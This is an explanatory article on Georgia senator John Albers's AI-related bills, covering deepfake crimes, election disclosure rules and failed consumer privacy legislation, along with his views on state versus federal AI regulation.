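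When senators asked about simulated and actual obscene acts, Albers replied that prosecutors would have discretion over the enhancement. He was right, because the enhancement applied only if the prosecutor notified the defendant by the arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charges. But the judge would have to apply it once the jury found that the defendant used AI. A prosecutor could also threaten a longer sentence to obtain a guilty plea.

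The ACLU of Georgia raised a similar objection to House Bill 1161 of 2026, which requires 30 days in prison for every mile of certain police chases, calling distance an arbitrary measure with little relationship to harm. The Judicial Council of Georgia's *Weekly Legislative Report* (2026) lists Albers as the bill's Senate sponsor. The bill became law without the governor's signature. A penalty enhancement limited to impersonating real people or defrauding large numbers of victims would have fitted Albers's argument about AI better.

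### Election deepfakes and free speech

The crime in the House version applied only to people with ties to a candidate, party or political committee. Democratic Representative Long Tran defended it by citing a robocall before New Hampshire's 2024 primary that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told Democrats not to vote. A consultant who had worked for a rival candidate commissioned that call, so a similar law might have applied to him. It would not have covered a prankster or a foreign government. The crime did not require AI, so a campaign that spliced a recording by hand could also have broken the law.

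Williams reported that Charlice Byrd, a Republican, called the bill "Soviet-style control" and asked, "Who decides what's deceptive?" Prosecutors could have brought charges only if the State Election Board recommended them, and a jury would have had to convict. But a candidate could have asked a judge to block a video without waiting for the board, so rival candidates might have fought over court orders in the last days of a campaign.

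Thomas answered that the text exempted satire, parody, art and journalism, according to the Georgia Recorder's *Georgia House passes bill to criminalize using AI-generated political ads intended to*. The bill also allowed AI content, satirical or not, in campaign advertisements that carried a disclosure naming the sponsor and everyone the advertisement impersonated, stating that AI was used and warning that the events might not have happened. In a video, the disclosure had to fill at least 30 percent of the picture's height for 30 percent of the running time. The satire exemption did not cover this disclosure requirement, so a campaign that ran an unlabeled satire could avoid prosecution but still owe a fine of at least $10,000.

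Recent rulings suggest that a court might strike down such a rule. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal judge struck down a California law on election deepfakes after the maker of a Kamala Harris parody challenged it. The judge had earlier objected that the label California required could cover such a video's whole screen. Public Citizen records that a court also struck down Hawaii's law. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's law but did not decide whether it was constitutional. The judge found that the same satirist had not shown that the law threatened his labeled parodies, and that a legislator who joined him had waited too long to sue.

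Georgia's text was narrower than California's because it covered only people connected to campaigns and required an intent to deceive. It still restricted false speech, however, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. The Court has treated lies about voting itself differently. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), it said it did not doubt that a state may ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A ban on fake recordings that give the wrong election date is therefore much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a ban on fake recordings of a candidate insulting farmers.

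Jasmine Clark, a Democrat, voted no because she thought the bill did too little. A rich campaign could spread deepfakes for most of the year and stop 90 days before the election, when the damage would be hard to undo. A longer period would meet her objection but restrict more speech. Scott Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, said the 2024 election had not borne out the widespread fears about deepfakes. That was only one election, though, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

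### How the bill died

The Senate did not vote on the House's version before the 2025 session ended, and it rejected the changes on January 28, 2026. Public Citizen and LegiList's *SB 9* both record the bill as having failed that month, but the Georgia State Senate's *2026 Composite Status* (2026) lists it as "Senate Disagreed to House Substitute". After such a vote, the House can give up its changes or insist on them, and the chambers can appoint a conference committee to write a compromise.

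None of this happened, and the bill died when the session ended on April 2, 2026. The Senate's record shows no further step by March 27, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* still lists the January vote as the last action.

### House Bill 171

The House passed its own bill on AI-generated obscene images of children, House Bill 171, by a vote of 160–0 on February 26, 2025. Thomas presented the election version of Senate Bill 9 as a companion to that bill. Both chambers had voted overwhelmingly to criminalize the images, but in separate bills. The House could have sent Senate Bill 9 to the governor by passing it unchanged.

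Senate committees kept rewriting House Bill 171. In March 2025 the Judiciary Committee's version, the Georgia General Assembly's *substitute to HB 171*, left out the sentence enhancement and reduced the crime to a misdemeanor for some teenage offenders. It also created a felony for operating a children's chatbot that describes obscene conduct to a child, if the operator should have known this was likely. Days later, the Rules Committee's *substitute to HB 171* restored the enhancement and dropped the lighter treatment for teenagers.

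The last version, a March 2026 *substitute to HB 171*, had a more serious problem. It raised the age limit to 18 but replaced the obscenity test with a ban on AI images that are "harmful to a minor", without requiring in the operative sentence that the image show a minor. Read literally, that sentence would have made it a felony for an adult to generate a sexual image of an invented adult, even if no child ever saw it. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot limit adults to material fit for children. The draft also added a crime to the sex offender registry but cited a section where the bill no longer created that crime.

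The Rules Committee approved this version on March 27, 2026, but the Senate never voted on it, according to the action list in *Crimes and offenses; obscenity; repeal and replace Code Section 16-12-80*, from the legislative tracking service PRIA. PRIA nevertheless labels the bill "Passed", apparently because the House had passed it.

The House tried once more by rewriting Senate Bill 594, on digital identity fraud, to include the image crime, the enhancement and the election rules. The Georgia General Assembly's *substitute to SB 594* reduced the label on election videos to 25 percent of the picture's height and required it to disclose only the use of AI. The House passed the substitute 159–6 on March 25, 2026, but PRIA's *Internet and E-mail Fraud; the criminal offense of digital identity fraud; establish* lists no Senate vote on the combined text.

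### What Georgia law covers now

Georgia still has no specific crime of distributing an AI-generated obscene image of a child who does not exist. A 2003 federal law covers obscene images of minors whether or not the minors exist, and its minimum sentence for distribution is five years, longer than the minimum Albers proposed. Georgia's law on harassment with sexual images still applies to sexual deepfakes of adults, and the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such deepfakes without consent. Georgia has no extra penalty for using AI to write fraudulent emails.

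Governor Brian Kemp signed Senate Bill 540, the chatbot law. It prohibits sexually explicit interactions between AI systems and minors, according to the Georgia Senate Press Office's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540 to Protect Children* (2026). The ban covers some of the conduct that the 2025 drafts of House Bill 171 would have made a felony.

The legislature left elections without a rule specific to deepfakes. In the November 2026 campaign, a candidate's staff could publish an unlabeled fake video of an opponent without committing the crime that the House had twice voted to create through Senate bills. The opponent could still sue for defamation, but a court would be unlikely to decide the case before election day.

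## Data privacy bills and Albers's views on who should regulate AI

Georgia has no general law on what companies may do with personal data. Albers sponsored two bills to create one, Senate Bill 473 in 2024 and Senate Bill 111 in 2025, and the Senate passed both. Governor Brian Kemp signed Senate Bill 111, but by then it dealt only with tax credits for donations to rural hospitals.

### What happened to the bills

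The Senate passed Senate Bill 473 37–15 on February 27, 2024, according to LegiScan's *GA SB473*. A House committee approved a revised version on March 20, but the full House never voted on it. After his study committee recommended a privacy law, Albers tried again with Senate Bill 111, which four of the committee's five other senators also sponsored. The Senate passed it 53–2 on March 3, 2025.

The House technology committee approved that bill too, but on March 27 the House sent it back to committee instead of voting on it, according to LegiScan's *GA SB111*. In Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker say the bill stalled because the House would not pass a privacy law in the business-friendly form the Senate preferred, but they do not name the objectors. The Democrats who publicly criticized the bill were in the minority, so it was probably Republicans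 who decided not to hold a vote.

In March 2026 the House Judiciary Committee replaced every privacy provision with a new definition of the rural hospitals whose donors can claim a tax credit. Albers responded with the Georgia General Assembly's *Sen Floor Amend 1* (2026), which would have restored the privacy act and kept the hospital text. LegiScan dates the amendment March 31, two days before the session ended, and lists it only as "Proposed". If the Senate had adopted it, the House would have had to vote again, and both the hospital and privacy provisions might have failed.

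The Senate accepted the House version 48–0 on April 2, and Kemp signed it on May 11. The final text, Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 111* (2026), does not mention consumer data. LegiScan still lists the law under its old title, the "Georgia Consumer Privacy Protection Act", so anyone who checks only the title and status would think Georgia has a privacy law.

### Which companies the bills covered

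Both bills used the same thresholds. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 111* (2025), in the version the Senate passed, applied only to companies with more than $25 million in revenue. A company also had to either handle the personal information of at least 175,000 Georgia consumers in a year, or handle that of at least 25,000 and earn more than half its revenue from selling personal information.

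Suppose an Atlanta company runs a dating app with 200,000 users in Georgia and has $20 million in revenue. The bill would not apply because the company's revenue is too low, even though it has data on its users' sexual orientation and often their location. If its revenue grew to $26 million, it would have to comply in full. If it then kept data on only 170,000 Georgians, it would be exempt again, unless it made most of its money by selling data.

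A revenue threshold protects small businesses from legal costs, but the harm a company can do with personal data depends more on the data it holds than on its revenue. A data broker with revenue of $24 million could have sold information about every adult in Georgia without having any duties under the bill.

The bill also exempted banks and other financial institutions, insurers, healthcare providers, airlines and government bodies. Federal privacy rules already apply to much of the data that banks and hospitals hold, but the bill exempted these institutions entirely, including any data those rules don't cover.

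### Consumers' rights and how the state would enforce them

A consumer could have asked a company what personal data it had about her, corrected mistakes in it, obtained a copy and had it deleted. The company would have had 45 days to respond and could have extended that once by another 45. She could also have refused the sale of her data, targeted advertising and some kinds of profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

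The company would have needed a person's consent before using sensitive data, such as a medical diagnosis, religious belief or precise location. It could have used most other data until the person objected. The bill banned retaliation against people who used their rights, but it let a company offer a different price or quality of service to someone who had opted out.

Only the attorney general could have enforced the law. He would have had to give a company 60 days' notice, and he could not have sued if it fixed the violation and promised in writing not to repeat it. Otherwise, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to $7,500 per violation. A company that honored consumers' rights and followed a recognized privacy framework would have had a defense.

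If the dating app had sold a woman's location after she told it to stop, and a stalker had used the data to find her, she could not have sued the company for violating the act. She could have complained to the attorney general, but he might have had other priorities, and the company might have avoided any penalty by stopping the sales.

Privacy Daily's *Businesses Rave About Ga. Privacy Bill* (2025) reports that Representative Imani Barnes, a Democrat, raised the same problem at a House hearing in March 2025, when she asked what would happen to consumers if the attorney general did not take their case. Albers replied that many other states with privacy laws handle enforcement the same way. That is a good answer to the charge that his bill was unusual, but Representative Long Tran had already argued that enforcement in some of those states was lax.

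Georgia's courts have since given some victims of data theft another remedy. In *Bland v. Urology of Greater Atlanta* (2025), the state Court of Appeals let patients sue a medical practice after hackers stole their data. According to Chambers, it was the first Georgia appellate decision to recognize a duty to protect personal data against foreseeable cyberattacks. But the ruling concerns stolen data, so it may not help someone whose data a company chose to sell.

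### Where the privacy bill touched AI

Senate Bill 111 never mentioned AI. It would have affected AI mainly through the right to refuse profiling in decisions about matters such as loans, housing, insurance, jobs and healthcare, but the bill's exemptions excluded many of those decisions.

| Use of AI | Effect of Senate Bill 111 |
|---|---|
| A bank's software scores a loan application | None, because banks were exempt |
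| An employer's software ranks job applicants | None, because the bill excluded data about applicants and employees |
| A landlord above the thresholds scores prospective tenants with its own software | Tenants could refuse the profiling |
| A developer trains a model on public social media posts | None, because the bill excluded public information |
| A store runs face recognition on its security video | Probably no need for consent, because the bill's definition of biometric data excluded data generated from video |

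Companies would also have had to write a risk assessment for profiling that might foreseeably lead to unfair treatment, unlawful discrimination or financial injury, weighing the benefits against the risks and explaining how safeguards reduced them. This was the bill's most useful rule for AI, since it would have made a company think about errors before anyone complained. But only the attorney general could have demanded to see an assessment. The duty also applied only to processing that began on or after July 1, 2026, so a company could have argued that a scoring system it already used needed no assessment.

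The bill was less clear about training AI on customers' data. Suppose a retailer wanted to train a chatbot on customers' messages. It would normally have needed consent to use data for a purpose incompatible with those in its privacy notice, but the bill allowed "internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology", which probably covered training the chatbot. The retailer would have had to show that using the messages was necessary and proportionate. If a customer later asked it to delete her messages, it would have had to remove them from its records, but the bill did not address whether it also had to retrain the chatbot.

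### What industry and consumer groups wanted

Industry groups liked the bills because they resembled other states' laws. BSA (2024), which represents software companies, thanked Albers for his work on Senate Bill 473 and noted its own support for privacy laws in Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia. The Technology Association of Georgia testified that Senate Bill 111 was "substantially similar" to existing state laws. A company that already complies with Virginia's law could have extended the same system to Georgia at little cost.

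Consumer groups objected to the bills' resemblance to Virginia's law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, gave Senate Bill 111 an F. EPIC's *Georgia Consumer Privacy and Protection Act (SB 111)* (2025) traces the Virginia law to a draft by Amazon and calls Georgia's version even friendlier to industry. Consumer Reports' letter to Albers and a cosponsor, *S.B 473, Georgia Consumer Privacy Protection Act* (2024), opposed the first bill unless the legislature amended it. The next year, Consumer Reports joined EPIC in opposing the second bill outright. The ACLU of Georgia wanted stronger limits on the collection and sale of biological data.

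These rights do little for people who don't use them. That is a stronger objection than Amazon's authorship, which does not make a law bad. Someone whose data was held by 100 companies would have had to find and write to all 100. California requires companies to honor a browser setting that automatically opts people out of data sales, but Albers's bill did not. Christopher Bruce of the ACLU of Georgia proposed requiring companies to get people's permission first.

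In September 2024, Renzo Soto of the technology trade group TechNet told Albers's study committee not to impose blanket bans on AI or automated decisions. He wanted restrictions only on specific uses with a demonstrated risk of unacceptable harm, and he opposed a public registry of AI systems, according to Sightseers Delight's *Georgia lawmakers exploring actions on artificial intelligence*.

Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation asked for understandable disclosures, limits on data collection, and a right to see, correct or delete data, including some that companies had inferred. He also wanted an oversight body to investigate complaints, as the Georgia Senate recorded.

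The text of Senate Bill 111 covered much of Denton's list. But it limited collection based on the purposes each company disclosed, so a company with a broadly worded privacy notice could have collected a great deal of data.

Albers told the House committee that the only opposition came from people who wanted a stronger bill. "I don't want this to become something on the level of California," he said, according to Privacy Daily's *Ga. House Panel Clears Comprehensive Privacy Bill* (2025). He had also warned that amendments making the bill less like other states' laws would probably kill it. The bill failed without such amendments, although a stronger version might have lost more Republican votes than it gained Democratic ones.

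### Albers's case for AI

Albers thinks AI will change almost everything and that Georgia should embrace it. At a joint committee meeting before the study committee existed, he compared AI to the invention of the wheel, according to The Center Square's *Georgia lawmakers weigh whether AI legislation needed*. In July 2024 he said schools should teach students to use AI constructively, much as they had adapted to calculators. In a WUGA interview that month, he predicted that AI would help cure cancer and let people live decades longer (*Georgia Senator John Albers sees opportunities and risks in AI*, 2024).

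Albers also makes an economic argument. In February 2025 he told the Georgia Recorder that Georgia, which calls itself the best state for business, would lose that position if it were not also "the No. 1 place for AI". He did not define the phrase, which could mean that a state leads in using AI, leads in building data centers or has the fewest rules. Only the last of these clearly conflicts with regulation.

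In his *August 2024 Newsletter*, which he said he wrote partly with AI, Albers argued that a privacy law could help innovation (Albers, 2024). He reasoned that people who trust companies with their data will buy more online, and that companies that must protect data will invest in better security. The argument may be true of security, where a breach is costly and visible, but it is weaker for the sale of data, because companies that sell data lose money when customers refuse to allow it.

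The risks Albers named in the interview and the newsletter were loss of privacy, bias, misuse and job losses, especially in white-collar work. He told workers to be flexible and learn the technology, and he expected AI to create new jobs in healthcare. He did not mention AI helping people build weapons or escaping human control in either piece. His colleague Max Burns came closer to raising such risks when he cited HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to support Albers's AI board bill.

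### The letter against a federal moratorium

In May 2025 the US House passed President Trump's budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI. The following month, more than 250 state legislators from both parties signed a letter asking Congress to remove the moratorium.

Six of the letter's signers were Georgians, Capitol Beat reported. Albers signed with two Republican representatives, Todd Jones and Gary Richardson, and three Democrats, Sam Park, Tanya Miller and Scott Holcomb. The letter argued that states had already passed AI laws to inform consumers, govern their own technology purchases, and protect patients and artists. It said the moratorium could wipe out those laws and leave people "vulnerable to harm".

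Albers mostly criticized Congress. He said its members had done nothing so far and "we must act to protect our citizens and businesses." He added that people who could not balance a budget were unlikely to deal with something as complex as AI. Jones, who chaired the House technology committee, objected more to the length of the freeze because AI was changing so fast.

Albers's main stated reason for leaving AI regulation to the states is federal inaction, not a belief that it belongs to them. In September 2024 he said that lawmakers would love one standard for all 50 states but did not expect it soon. In February 2025 he said federal action would be great, because there was "a patchwork of different laws", but he doubted that Congress would ever deliver it.

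The House text of the moratorium exempted laws with criminal penalties, so Albers's Senate Bill 9 would probably have survived. The profiling rules in his Senate Bill 111 were at greater risk, because the moratorium covered automated decision systems as well as AI models.

### One national rule or fifty state rules

Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law. One argument for it is that an AI model is the same product in Atlanta and Seattle. If every state defines AI differently and requires different notices, a company with ten employees must pay lawyers to compare the laws, while Google can spread that cost over billions of users. One large state may also set the rules for everyone, because building one product is cheaper than building fifty. Albers did not want California's privacy rules in Georgia, so he has reason to take this argument seriously.

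Congressman Rich McCormick had asked Georgia's senators to leave AI to Congress. Senator Brandon Beach said McCormick was also concerned about competition with China. TechNet has asked Congress for a single privacy law that overrides state laws, which it called essential to federal AI policy. TechNet counted 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws.

These are good arguments for a national standard, but the moratorium would have stopped states from acting for ten years without setting one or adding any new federal protection. Albers's own privacy bill would have overridden conflicting city and county rules, so he accepts the value of uniformity within Georgia. But his bill would have replaced those rules with a state law.

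Uniformity also matters more for some rules than for others. Fifty different safety tests for the same model would waste effort, and a model that helped someone build a biological weapon would endanger people far beyond one state. But a rule on whether Georgia landlords may let software reject tenants governs conduct in Georgia, and landlords can follow it without the developer changing the model.

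### Where preemption stands

The US Senate voted 99–1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Later that year, Republican leaders in Congress tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill but dropped the plan. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges or Congress.

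The order also called for a draft federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety or state governments' own use of AI. The second exception supports Albers's reply to McCormick about the AI board bill.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). But according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026), the only one with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a weak measure on AI's electricity costs. In late September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves.

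In a telephone poll of 1,000 likely Georgia voters from October 7 to 15, nearly seven in ten said the US government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. The figure was 61 percent among Republicans and 82 percent among Democrats (Donastorg 2026, *AJC poll*). The question did not ask about state governments, so it doesn't measure support for Albers's view that states should act while Congress does not.

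In the same poll, 61 percent of respondents, including 47 percent of Republicans, opposed building more AI data centers in Georgia, which already has more data center space under construction than any other state. If Albers wants Georgia to be the leading state for AI, he may find it easier to win voters' support for new rules on the industry than for more data centers.
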